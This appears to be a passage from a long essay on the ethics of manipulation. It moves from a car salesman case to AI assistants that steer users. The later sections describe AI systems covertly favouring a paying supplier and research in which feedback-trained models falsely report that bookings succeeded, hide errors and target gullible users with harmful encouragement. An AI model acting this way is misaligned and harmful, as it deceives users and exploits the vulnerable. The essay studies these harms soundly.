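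A *sincere* salesman thinks the car is right for Ana, but hides his commission because he fears it would make her reject good advice. On Mills's definition he is not manipulating her, because he believes his reasons are good. He is probably not manipulating her on Klenk's definition either, if he takes care to show her why the car suits her. On Noggle's 1996 definition, he is manipulating her if he tries to make her think he is neutral, because he wants her to believe something false. He is not if he just keeps quiet about his pay because he thinks it has no bearing on the car, since by his own standard he leaves out nothing relevant.

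An *indifferent* salesman, who has never asked himself whether the car suits the buyer, is Klenk's typical manipulator. Renzo's definition fits him less well, because he is not trying to make her choose badly or for the wrong reason.

The sincere salesman is the most difficult of the three, and Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, has a definition made for people like him. Breakey's *rational manipulation* has five conditions:

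1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of some accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the persuader to do this.

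The sincere salesman in (b) meets the first four. Ana might well take the commission as evidence that the estate car is not the best one for her, and he leaves it out for that reason. Breakey also treats mentioning it only in the small print as suppression.

So the verdict depends on the fifth condition. Breakey says that people expect salespeople, like politicians, to give only one side. In (a) Ana knew she was dealing with a salesman on commission, so she had good reason to look elsewhere for the drawbacks. In (b) she took him for an adviser. If he sat at a desk marked "customer advice" and asked about her needs, she had no compelling reason to expect a one-sided case. If he wore the same badge as the rest of the sales team and she merely assumed he was neutral, her complaint is weaker. Breakey adds that manipulation can occur when a persuader thinks his role is obvious but the listener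 has reason to think otherwise.

Breakey's fifth condition seems to explain the disagreement about (b) better than any theory of the salesman's state of mind. People who think every car buyer knows what a showroom is for will see an ordinary sale, while those who think he led Ana to expect something else will see a betrayal of trust. They can settle much of this disagreement by finding out what he did to create that expectation, without first agreeing on a definition.

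### What the small steps add

None of these definitions makes small steps manipulative in themselves. If the salesman had proposed the whole £19,091 package at once, he would still have been hiding his commission in (b), lying about the lender in (c) and nagging in (d). The case for manipulation in those versions therefore does not depend on the steps, though they may have made him more likely to succeed. In (a), any case for manipulation under the trickery, interference or mistake definitions does depend on the steps, and it would largely disappear if Ana saw the full price from the start.

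Under the definitions based on secrecy, the steps matter only if they conceal the total or the salesman's aim. Under Noggle's two definitions, they matter if they cause a particular fault, such as losing sight of the limit or believing that £13,481 is still roughly what she planned to spend. Under Renzo's, they matter only if they get in the way of a good reason to stop. Under Klenk's, the sequence is itself a method, so the test is whether the salesman cared what it would reveal to her.

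Steps can also wear people down, because refusing five times is harder than refusing once, especially when the same person keeps asking. Michael Cholbi (2014) argues that someone whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. On the pressure view, this is the main way steps could contribute to manipulation, and it applies far more to (d) than to (a), where nobody pressed Ana to say yes.

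Cohen's list comes closest to counting the series of steps as manipulative in itself. If the salesman planned all five recommendations before he met Ana, he was making her a pawn in a larger plan. But he would be at fault for the planning, as he would be if he had planned two large steps instead. A mathematics teacher also plans a series of steps, but wants the pupil to see the reasons for each one, so hardly any of these definitions would count the lessons as manipulative.

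### Naming the feature

Barnhill (2022) suggests assessing an influence without first choosing a definition of manipulation. When someone calls an influence manipulative, she proposes identifying the feature that prompted the charge and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, summarise her worry as getting "bogged down" in definitions and questions about what counts as manipulation. To apply her suggestion, a judge can ask Ana to repeat her complaint without the word "manipulate".

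| Version | The complaint | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "He kept me from thinking about my limit." | He mentioned the running total, or she never told him the limit. |
| (b) | "He let me think he was neutral." | She had good reason to know that he was selling. |
| (c) | "He lied about the lender." | She wanted the warranty anyway. |
| (d) | "He made me feel I owed him." | She would have paid the same without the nagging. |

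Each complaint involves evidence that someone could look for and an amount of money. For the lie, that amount is the price of the warranty. Stating the complaints this way also prevents a common mistake, in which one person proves that the salesman hid something, another replies that he never pressured her, and both think they are discussing the same charge.

The method has limits. If a law or a company's code of conduct forbids "manipulation", somebody has to define the word. Sunstein (2025), who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough, as long as it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. Features can also matter in combination, and the judge should then name the combination. A salesman who hides his commission *and* falsely says he gave up his lunch to help is doing something worse than either alone, because the pretended sacrifice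 makes his pretended neutrality more convincing.

Ana's friends may be unable to name any manipulative feature and say only that nobody in her position would freely spend £19,000 on a car. Sarah Skwire accused the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of reasoning in a similar way. She thought they called sales practices manipulative because they could not see why else poorer people would make such purchases, and that this showed contempt for those people's decisions. Whether or not she was fair to them, an expensive choice is not evidence of manipulation. If the judge can find only that the salesman gave Ana good reasons, which she was free to reject, she may simply have wanted a better car.

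## Deciding whether the influence was wrong

A judge who decides that the salesman manipulated Ana must still decide whether he wronged her. Noggle retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students agreed to pay attention to him only when he took a step towards the door. Soon he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle counts this small-step influence as manipulation, but most people would call it a prank. To show that the salesman wronged Ana, the judge needs a view about when and why manipulation is wrong.

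### Is manipulation always wrong?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a range of positions, from very strict to very relaxed:

- Manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences.
- Manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but more important considerations can outweigh the wrong.
- Manipulation is presumably wrong, but some contexts, such as a play or a football match, remove the presumption, and then it is not wrong at all. Where the presumption stands, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong. Marcia Baron defends a view like this.
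- Manipulation is not even typically bad, which is Shlomo Cohen's view.

Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that no single fault, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, occurs in every case of manipulation. He also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people get along where plain argument would fail. His examples in *An Elusive Concept* (2025) include a parent who tells a small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up, and someone running late who exaggerates the reason so that a touchy colleague won't feel slighted. Cohen accepts that manipulation is often bad, but he still has to explain what is wrong with the bad cases. One objection is that he uses the word so broadly that it no longer carries the criticism people usually intend by it.

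Two stories about Irving and Tonya show how the positions differ. In one, Irving is an interrogator who tricks Tonya into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. In the other, Irving is a friend who manipulates Tonya into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back.

| Position | The interrogator | The friend |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | Wrong, even to save lives | Wrong |
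| Wrong unless outweighed | Justified, but an honest method would be better | Justified, but an honest method would be better |
| Presumed wrong (Baron) | Not wrong at all if the context removes the presumption, otherwise outweighed | Probably outweighed |
| Not typically bad (Cohen) | Depends on the details | Depends on the details |

Few philosophers would condemn the interrogator. They might think his trick is wrong but outweighed, or not wrong at all, but the difference matters only if he could have used an honest method. Suppose Tonya would reveal the location in return for a phone call to her mother. He ought to offer her the call if the trick is wrong but outweighed, but he has no moral reason to prefer the honest method if her crime has removed the presumption against manipulating her.

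The philosopher Sophie Gibert thinks nothing wrong remains in such cases. In her example, a negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and owes him no apology afterwards. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that nobody owes the hostage-taker an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up normally violates their rights. So even if the negotiator owes no apology, manipulation may still need a justification.

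Irving, the friend, still seems to do some wrong, because it would be better if he could keep Tonya away by reminding her why she left. But he is protecting an intention she formed herself, while the salesman wore down Ana's limit.

A showroom doesn't remove the presumption as fully as a football pitch does. Parmer suggests that competitive conventions can make manipulation permissible when they serve goods that the competitors share, such as the pleasure of a good game. This is a better defence for a basketball player who taunts an opponent into taking risky shots than it is for the salesman. Buyers expect one-sided praise, so convention probably permits what he says about the estate car in version (a). But in (b) Ana didn't know that she was dealing with an opponent, and no convention lets him lie about the lender, as he does in (c).

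### If Ana is glad she bought the car

Suppose the automatic braking prevents a serious crash in the first winter, and Ana never regrets spending the money. Whether the salesman still wronged her depends on what makes manipulation wrong.

The most obvious explanation is *harm*, though hardly anyone defends it as the only one. If it were, Ana would have little to complain about, since she ended up better off. She could object that the salesman put her savings at risk, but even that complaint would fail if he had good reason to think she would benefit. Helping people by manipulating them could never be wrong, and philosophers would have no reason to argue about well-meant nudges. Harm does make manipulation worse, so a judge still needs to know how much, if anything, Ana lost.

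Another explanation is loss of *autonomy*, meaning a person's control over their own decisions. On this view, Ana still has a complaint despite her good luck, because how much of her savings to spend on a car was her decision. The friend's case is harder to explain, since Tonya will have far more control over her life if she stays away. A defender can say that Irving reduces her control for an evening but protects it for years. That would explain why his trick is justified and why an honest method would be better.

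Sarah Buss argues that autonomy has little to do with whether manipulation is wrong. People who fall for manipulation still make their own choices, and an autonomous person need not object to all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Her critics answer that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve the goals they have chosen. That answer works for (b) and (c), where the salesman misled Ana. It works less well for (a), where she had all the facts but lost sight of one.

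The remaining explanation is that a manipulator treats a person as a thing. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", using them to get a result whether or not they are good reasons. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses the other person as a means even when acting for that person's good. On this view, the salesman wronged Ana even if the car saved her life, and even the friend imposes an aim on Tonya by making sure she reaches her goal. Versions of the view that draw on Kant may rule out every appeal to emotion. Irving would then be wrong to tell Tonya "remember how frightened you were", even though the reminder also gives her a good reason.

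Gibert thinks manipulation involves no special wrong and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. In one case she considers, Molly wants to date Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights and is adding this one to fit the case. Gibert's approach would still be easy for a judge to apply in (b) and (c), where the salesman plainly misled Ana. In (a) it is hard to name the right he infringed, unless buyers have a right to hear the running total.

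Patricia Greenspan thinks that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, and that these terms vary. Her view fits the difference between (a) and (b) well, because an adviser owes Ana more than a salesman does, no matter how much she likes the car.

### True reasons that leave something out

The sincere salesman, who thinks the car is right for Ana but hides his commission in case it puts her off, is an example of what Breakey calls rational manipulation. Breakey gives three reasons for thinking it wrong: the listener has not agreed to hear a selective case, the persuader replaces the listener's judgement with his own, and the listener then makes decisions about her own life on that basis.

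Leaving out a relevant fact can also do practical harm. Suppose a doctor recommends a treatment but doesn't mention a rare side effect because the patient would worry about it too much. The patient now correctly believes the treatment is worth having, but she can't defend that belief. If she reads about the side effect later, she may stop the treatment and distrust the doctor's next piece of advice.

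One defence is that listeners are responsible for their own beliefs and can look things up. Breakey answers that listeners don't know there is anything to look up, and that the same defence would excuse lying.

Stephen John offers a more serious one. He argues that most people idealise science, so when they see how scientists really work, they wrongly doubt well-supported findings. The "climategate" controversy had this effect on belief in global warming. John concludes that scientists sometimes have good reason to hide how science works. Breakey accepts that a rare emergency might justify suppressing a fact, but not a general policy of doing so. People also overestimate their own judgement, so a persuader who is sure that a fact would mislead others may be wrong.

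Breakey does not count it as suppression when a speaker puts the strongest points first or runs out of time. A judge can therefore ask whether the speaker would have mentioned the missing fact if the conversation had lasted another ten minutes. The salesman had time to discuss five purchases with Ana, so he could have mentioned his commission.

### Teachers and therapists

The mathematics teacher also leads someone to a distant conclusion by small steps, and may leave out true facts that would confuse a child. Breakey argues that this usually isn't wrong, because children have a weaker claim to decide such things for themselves and because good teaching gradually makes them able to. He also discusses David Godden's condition that the influence should leave people able to understand it later and to endorse it. A pupil who can solve equations can see why the lessons began with apples, but Ana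 left the showroom no better at judging what a car is worth.

Endorsement alone is not enough, because a person recruited into a cult by small steps may endorse every step. The pupil's endorsement is worth more because she can check the steps.

Therapists usually work with adults, who have a stronger claim than children to make their own decisions. One therapist might treat a fear of lifts by having the client stand near one, then step inside, then travel one floor. The client knows where these steps lead and has asked to go there. Another therapist might privately decide that a client should leave her husband, and over ten sessions ask questions that bring her to that conclusion. Each question may be fair, and she may well be happier afterwards, but she asked for help in thinking about her marriage, and the therapist led her to an answer he had already chosen.

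One useful question is whether the therapist would have accepted a different conclusion. If the client had decided to stay and he would have helped her do that, he was probably following her thinking. If he would have kept asking until she changed her mind, he was steering her. Similarly, we can ask whether Ana's salesman would have been content to sell her an £8,000 hatchback.

### Nudges and the crowded train

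A *nudge* is a deliberate, subtle change in how someone presents a choice, meant to help people choose better without forcing them. Some defenders of nudges argue that they can't be manipulative, because nobody can present a choice neutrally. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the fatality rate first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that does not excuse Jones for deliberately bumping his rival off the train.

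The story shows that the defence isn't enough on its own, but not that nudges are wrong. Jones hurt his rival's chances, while a manager who puts salad at eye level may be doing the customers some good. Jones could also have stood as still as the crowd allowed, whereas the manager has to put something at eye level, even if the food is arranged at random. So anyone judging the nudge has to ask why the manager chose this arrangement and what the alternatives were. *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (Dowding and Oprea, 2024) recommends comparing a nudge with whatever it would replace. If a supermarket already sells its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder, putting healthy food there instead may reduce total manipulation.

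Parmer (2023) points out in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that nudged people may still be reasoning well, because many of the rules of thumb that nudges exploit are good ones. But this also lets a designer use people's good sense to steer them towards the designer's own ends.

Sellers have to show their goods in some order. In one of Gibert's examples, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties seem cheap. Ana's salesman also had to discuss the details in some order, and he could reasonably say that taking them one at a time was natural, but he did not have to leave out the running total.

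The salesman might add that customers expect this kind of thing. Mark White, a critic of government nudges, thinks manipulation by businesses is less bad for that reason. Dowding and Oprea reply that an act doesn't stop being manipulative because its targets have become better at resisting it. Breakey disagrees, at least when the listener had compelling reason to expect a one-sided case. The two views are closer than they seem on whether the salesman did wrong. A buyer who expects a sales pitch can protect herself, which weakens her complaint, but that doesn't make the salesman's aim any better.

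### Imagining an honest explanation

Dowding and Oprea's *hypothetical disclosure test* is a way to judge how manipulative an influence is when the persuader never explained it. The judge writes down what the persuader would have said if he had meant to be truthful and to include everything relevant. For the cafeteria, it might be: "We put the salad here because people tend to take what's at eye level, and we'd like you to eat well." The judge then considers how embarrassed the persuader would be to say this, and whether the listener would feel manipulated on hearing it. Dowding and Oprea treat more embarrassment as a sign of more manipulation. They think whether the manipulation is acceptable depends on how the people affected weigh control over their own choices against being better off.

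Breakey's related "sunlight test" is whether the influence could still work if the listener understood and agreed to it. The two tests can give different results, so it helps to apply them separately.

An honest explanation of Ana's first step in (a) would be, "This car is £1,520 over your limit. It should be more reliable than an older one, and I earn more if you buy it." If he planned the whole path to keep her mind off the limit, an honest explanation of it would be, "I'm going to raise the price five times, so that you compare each figure with the last one and forget about the £8,000." The teacher could say, "We're starting with apples because you can't follow equations yet, but you'll be able to by the summer."

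| Influence | Would it still work? | Would the persuader be embarrassed? | Would the listener feel manipulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's first step | Probably | No | Probably not |
| The whole path, if he planned it to hide her limit | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| The mathematics lessons | Yes | No | No |
| Open nagging, as in (d) | Often | Perhaps | Yes |
| A surprise party | No | No | No |

The salesman would pass if only the first step were tested, and he might also pass if each later step were tested on its own. So whoever is judging has to test the whole sequence of steps as well. The teacher passes because a pupil who knew the plan, even one who found it daunting, could still learn from the lessons.

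If the salesman had no such plan and just discussed the cars in the usual order, his honest explanation would be milder: "If you take all my advice, you'll spend about £19,000." He could say that without embarrassment, but it might still lose him the sale. If it would, Ana's decision depended on her not seeing the total, even though he did not set out to hide it. He may have been careless with her money, which is a lesser fault than planning to make her forget her limit.

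The sunlight test detects concealment, not pressure, so it misses nagging and threats at gunpoint, which often work even when everyone can see what is happening. A surprise party fails the test, though the host has wronged nobody. Dowding and Oprea's questions handle nagging and surprise parties better, since the person who gives in to nagging may feel manipulated and the party guest probably won't.

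But those questions have weaknesses too. A shameless salesman is never embarrassed, and a shy man might hate to admit that he chose his shirt to impress a date. Dowding and Oprea also expect people to feel manipulated mainly when they disagree with the persuader's reasons, so a listener who likes the aim may excuse almost any method.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an influence is harmless, either. On Moore's reading of the *Phaedrus*, Socrates explained how to mislead people by small steps while he was misleading Phaedrus that way, and Phaedrus still fell for it. Many nudges would also pass. *Transparency and Nudging* reviews a group of experiments on default options in which telling people about the nudge mostly made no significant difference to what they chose.

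### Agreeing to it in advance

The surprise party is easier to defend if the guest has often said how much she loves surprises. T. M. Wilkinson argues that a manipulative nudge does not reduce people's autonomy if they have consented to it, as when someone gives a personal trainer permission to nudge them into exercising more. People even use such nudges on themselves, as in Cohen's example of someone who sets the alarm clock ten minutes fast to create a false sense of urgency.

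Suppose that Tonya, on the day she left her partner, had told Irving, "If I start talking about going back, do whatever it takes to stop me." His manipulation would then help carry out her own plan, which would remove an important objection to it. He would still have to judge what she had agreed to. "Whatever it takes" probably covers making her feel guilty about letting her sister down but not forging a letter from her partner. Irving also has to decide what to do if she says she has changed her mind. If it's because she is lonely on a Sunday evening, that is what she asked him to guard against. If she has learned something neither of them foresaw, he should help her think about it, because she asked him to protect a decision based on the facts she had then.

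Agreeing to listen to a salesman is much narrower consent. Ana agreed to hear his advice when she walked into the showroom, and in (a) she knew that he earned commission, but she did not agree to lose track of her limit. She could have consented to the whole path only if he had told her roughly what it might cost and she had a real chance to say no.

She could also have brought a friend and asked him to make her feel guilty about spending a penny over £8,000. He would be using the same method as the salesman in (d), but with her permission and in support of her own plan. But if the salesman truthfully said that eight-year-old cars of that model often need a new gearbox, the friend ought to stop and let her reconsider.

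## Judging an AI system that may have no aim

Most definitions of manipulation refer to the persuader's aim. They suit a car salesman, but philosophers disagree about whether an AI model has aims. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that definitions based on trickery work well when a fraudster uses a model as a tool, but less well when the steering comes from the model itself.

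In another fictional case, Leo visits his sister in Edinburgh ten times a year and asks an AI assistant to plan each weekend for at most £300. He lets it choose the train, hotel, restaurant, taxi and insurance. The assistant picks all five from one group of companies, Northway, which pays the assistant's developer a commission. Each choice costs £12 more than an equally good alternative, so Leo pays £300 a trip instead of £240, or £600 more over a year. Ana's salesman went over her limit at the first step, but every plan Leo gets is within his, so the limit never gives him a reason to look again.

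### Where the steering comes from

The assistant's preference for Northway could have one of three sources:

- **Instruction.** A manager at the developer added "prefer Northway" to the assistant's hidden instructions.
- **Training.** Nobody mentioned Northway. The developer trained the assistant to get as many completed bookings as possible, and people who see Northway's glossy packages are less likely to go away and compare prices.
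- **Accident.** Northway's name is common in the text from which the model learned, so it comes up often. Mentioning it never raised the assistant's score in training.

If a manager instructed the system to steer people, the manager has the aim, and a judge can ask the same questions about the manager as about Ana's salesman. The same is true of a user who has a model steer someone else. If Leo's sister had a chatbot write messages to get him to visit more often, the aim would be hers.

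When the system was given no instruction, the judge needs a test that does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Jessica Pepp and colleagues propose one in *Manipulative machines*, a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book. On their view, an influence is manipulation only if its tendency to affect people as it does helps to explain why it occurs. In their example, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a needless fear, but it has not manipulated her, because it isn't there because it frightens people. An algorithm meets the condition if it shows someone an advertisement because similar people tend to click on it. So does Leo's assistant in the training version, which recommends Northway because such recommendations led people to book. In the accident version, the assistant is more like the mud, since the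 recommendation's effect on people does not help to explain why the assistant makes it.

Pepp and colleagues defend this meaning of "manipulation" mainly on practical grounds, and don't insist that people already use the word this way. Regulators want to find sources of repeated harmful influence, and can do so more easily if they don't have to prove what a person or an AI system was thinking.

If the developer notices that revenue has risen and keeps this version of the model for that reason, steering that began by accident now persists because it works. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe something similar in recommender systems. Companies keep retraining and adjusting these systems, which can favour long-term manipulation that raises profits, even if they train each version only for short-term results. *Manipulation and the AI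 Act* (2025) suggests that foreseeable harm could replace the requirement of an intention to manipulate, as it does in negligence. Lack of intention is a weak excuse once the developer knows about the bias.

The developer can test which explanation is right. If deleting the hidden instruction removes the bias, the instruction caused it. If it doesn't, the developer can retrain a copy on a different score, such as whether customers still think the trip was good value a month later. If the bias then fades, it probably came from training, but if it remains, it is more likely to be an accident. Outsiders can't usually run the second test, which is one reason the developer should have to explain the bias.

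### How training can favour small shifts

Training can change more than a choice of hotel. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied what happens when developers reward a system for satisfying people whose preferences it can alter. Standard methods assume one fixed measure of what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues instead use a measure R that depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions. Training for satisfaction over H conversations then means maximising

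R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + … + R(θ_H−1)

This notation leaves out the symbols for the situation and the system's reply. The person gives each rating by the standards they hold at the time, so a reply affects both the current rating and the standards they will use for the next one.

In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. The total is zero after two conversations and positive from the third onwards. A system that maximises the total over three or more conversations will therefore make Bob a conspiracy theorist, against his original wishes.

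Bob changes all at once, but the same arithmetic can favour gradual change. Suppose Leo rates the assistant's hotel suggestions out of ten, and at first gives 6 to a hotel that matches his taste. A hotel one notch more luxurious than his taste gets a point less than a matching one would, but it raises his taste by a notch, which adds a point to all his later ratings. His taste can rise by at most four notches. A hotel more than one notch from his taste gets 0 and doesn't change his taste.

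| What the assistant suggests | Ratings over ten conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A matching hotel every time | 6 ten times | 60 |
| One notch up once, then matching hotels | 5, then 7 nine times | 68 |
| One notch up four times, then matching hotels | 5, 6, 7, 8, then 10 six times | 86 |
| Four notches up every time | 0 ten times | 0 |

Training could arrive at the third row like this:

1. The developer adds up the ratings that Leo and people like him give over ten conversations, and trains the assistant for the total.
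2. The assistant's suggestions vary somewhat at random, so some series include a hotel one notch up.
3. Those series lose a point early on and gain more later, so they end with higher totals.
4. Training makes the suggestions in high-scoring series more likely, and further rounds add further notches.

Leo can develop expensive tastes without anyone wanting him to, and without those tastes being part of the calculation. Small steps work better than a leap because Leo would reject a leap, as listeners in the bounded-confidence model do. If the developer trained the assistant on each conversation separately, suggesting a hotel one notch up would only lose a point, so the assistant would keep suggesting hotels that match Leo's tastes.

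Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after moving to the second. They prove that if the long-run average rating after this change is higher than the best achievable without it, training over a long enough series will favour the change.

Shorter series are not always safer, though. Clickbait gets a good score today but reduces trust later, so the damage shows up only in a longer series. Rating everything by the person's first preferences would protect Leo's budget, but a therapy chatbot trained this way might keep encouraging the unhealthy thoughts that a client endorsed at the first session. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is far too cautious. One of them allows only influence that the person would welcome in every state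 of mind they could reach, which in Bob's case rules out everything except leaving him alone.

Leo's satisfaction at the end is therefore poor evidence for a judge. He gives the hotels 10 because the assistant has changed his standard for rating them. What he wanted before the first conversation is better evidence, as it was with Ana. But the mathematical result is about an idealised system, and does not show that any company's assistant behaves like this.

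### Training on approval in practice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval produces steering that nobody asked for. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users.

In one setting, a user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly if it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant avoided mentioning it in three ways. It said that the booking had gone through, kept asking for details as though nothing had happened, or raised doubts about the trip, for instance by asking about the weather in New York. The doubts are the most relevant here because they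 could weaken the user's intention to travel, and the researchers had never told the model to discourage anyone.

In another setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encourage them, while treating the rest properly. Checking a sample of conversations can miss this behaviour, because a random sample of 100 users would contain none of the gullible ones 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13). Showing that the assistant treated most customers well is therefore not enough to answer Leo's complaint.

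On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often did no worse than before. Adding safety training helped only a little. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When Williams and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, it was heavily slanted towards justifying whatever training had rewarded. So a judge who asks an assistant why it chose Northway may learn as little as the experimenters did from voters who defended answers they had never given.

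The experiment is good evidence that training can produce unintended steering. It is weaker evidence about people, because the users were simulated. It provides no evidence about gradual change, because no conversation lasted more than two turns. The mathematics covers long series, but the experiment did not test any.

### Four standards for Leo's assistant

In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues list four things to look for: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They leave open which of these a definition of manipulation must include. A system has an *incentive* to steer a person if doing so raises its score in training. It has *intent*, in their special sense, if it steers systematically, in a way that one can understand as reasoning or planning towards some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of the attempt.

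In the training version, Leo's assistant has an incentive that he knows nothing about. Intent is harder to establish. One sign would be that the steering adapts. If another company's packages became better at closing sales, the assistant would steer towards those instead after further training. Whether Leo was harmed depends on what the assistant is compared with. A neutral assistant would have saved him £60 a trip. With no assistant, he might have spent an evening searching and paid £290, in which case the Northway trip cost him £10 more but saved him the evening. Carroll and colleagues warn that choosing any such baseline involves a value judgement. The neutral assistant seems the fairer one here, since Leo is complaining about the bias and not about having an assistant.

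Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation without requiring incentives, intent or covertness. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, the person has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, but doesn't have to think well. Tarsney wants researchers to be able to roughly reproduce the conditions with real people, without anyone having to decide what is good for those people.

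To apply this to Leo, a judge would show him both plans, with the prices and whatever is public about the commission, and give him an evening to decide. If he chooses the £240 trip, the recommendation counts as manipulative, whether it came from an instruction, from training or by accident. This makes the standard easy to use when nobody can establish an aim, but the standard also covers innocent mistakes. An assistant that sends Leo to a restaurant that closed last month has moved him away from the choice he would endorse, but few people would call that manipulation.

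The standard can also be too lenient, because it depends only on what the person ends up choosing. Suppose the assistant falsely says that the cheaper hotel has bedbugs, and Leo would have preferred the more expensive hotel anyway. The statement meets Tarsney's separate definition of deception, but the standard doesn't count it as manipulative, since it moved Leo towards the choice he would endorse. Renzo's "wrong reason" clause would count it as manipulation.

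Tarsney admits that testing even one model properly would take thousands of hours of human work. He suggests having other AI systems add missing context to what a model writes, and requiring companies to disclose the model, the prompt and the unedited output. Disclosing the prompt would expose an instruction to prefer Northway, but not a bias from training.

The EU's AI Act sets a legal standard in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025. As quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, it bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting how people behave. The words "or the effect" matter for a system without an aim. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when there is no intention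 to manipulate. The word "purposefully" fits awkwardly with that reading, and a developer whose model had picked up a bias by accident would presumably rely on that word.

Leo's bigger difficulty is that the ban applies only if significant harm is reasonably likely, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. An extra £60 on a weekend away probably falls below that threshold. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that trivial harms can add up, as when someone loses an afternoon to scrolling, and eventually years. By the same reasoning, £600 a year might be significant for someone on a low income. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) do not settle such a case by themselves, because they are not binding and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*,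 a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Developers can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to Pingen (2025).

Article 50 of the same Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, does little to help Leo. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, which Leo already knew. It does not require them to disclose what the AI is for, though in the label experiment only that kind of disclosure reduced persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model in the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how. Those rules don't cover chatbots, but under a similar rule for assistants, Leo would have been told about Northway.

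Developers' own rules could be stricter than the law. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report that several developers now refer to manipulation or related ideas in public documents, among them OpenAI in its Model Spec. But a rule against manipulation needs a way to recognise it. Akbulut's team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, counts eight tactics:

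- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Leo's assistant used none of these tactics. It calmly and truthfully told him that a Northway hotel was near his sister's flat and had good reviews. A developer who counted only these tactics would find nothing wrong. A rule about conflicts of interest would protect Leo better, so a judge should look for one in the version of the developer's documents that applied when he booked.

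| Standard | Instruction | Training | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues' four features | All four may be present | All four may be present, but intent is hard to show | Covert and perhaps harmful, but without incentive or intent |
| Tarsney's comparison | Manipulative if Leo would choose the £240 trip | Same | Same |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Probably too little harm | Probably too little harm, and "purposefully" is open to dispute | Same as for training |
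| The eight tactics | None present | None present | None present |

Tarsney's comparison is the best place to start, because it shows whether Leo has anything to complain about and works even if the system has no aim. But it can't show who should answer for the loss. To decide that, the judge has to return to the source of the steering, which might lead to the manager who wrote the instruction, the people who chose what to reward in training, or whoever found the accident and left it alone.

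### Tactics and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation causes *process harm* by undermining someone's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. It causes *outcome harm* if it changes the person's beliefs or actions to their disadvantage. They measured the two separately in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

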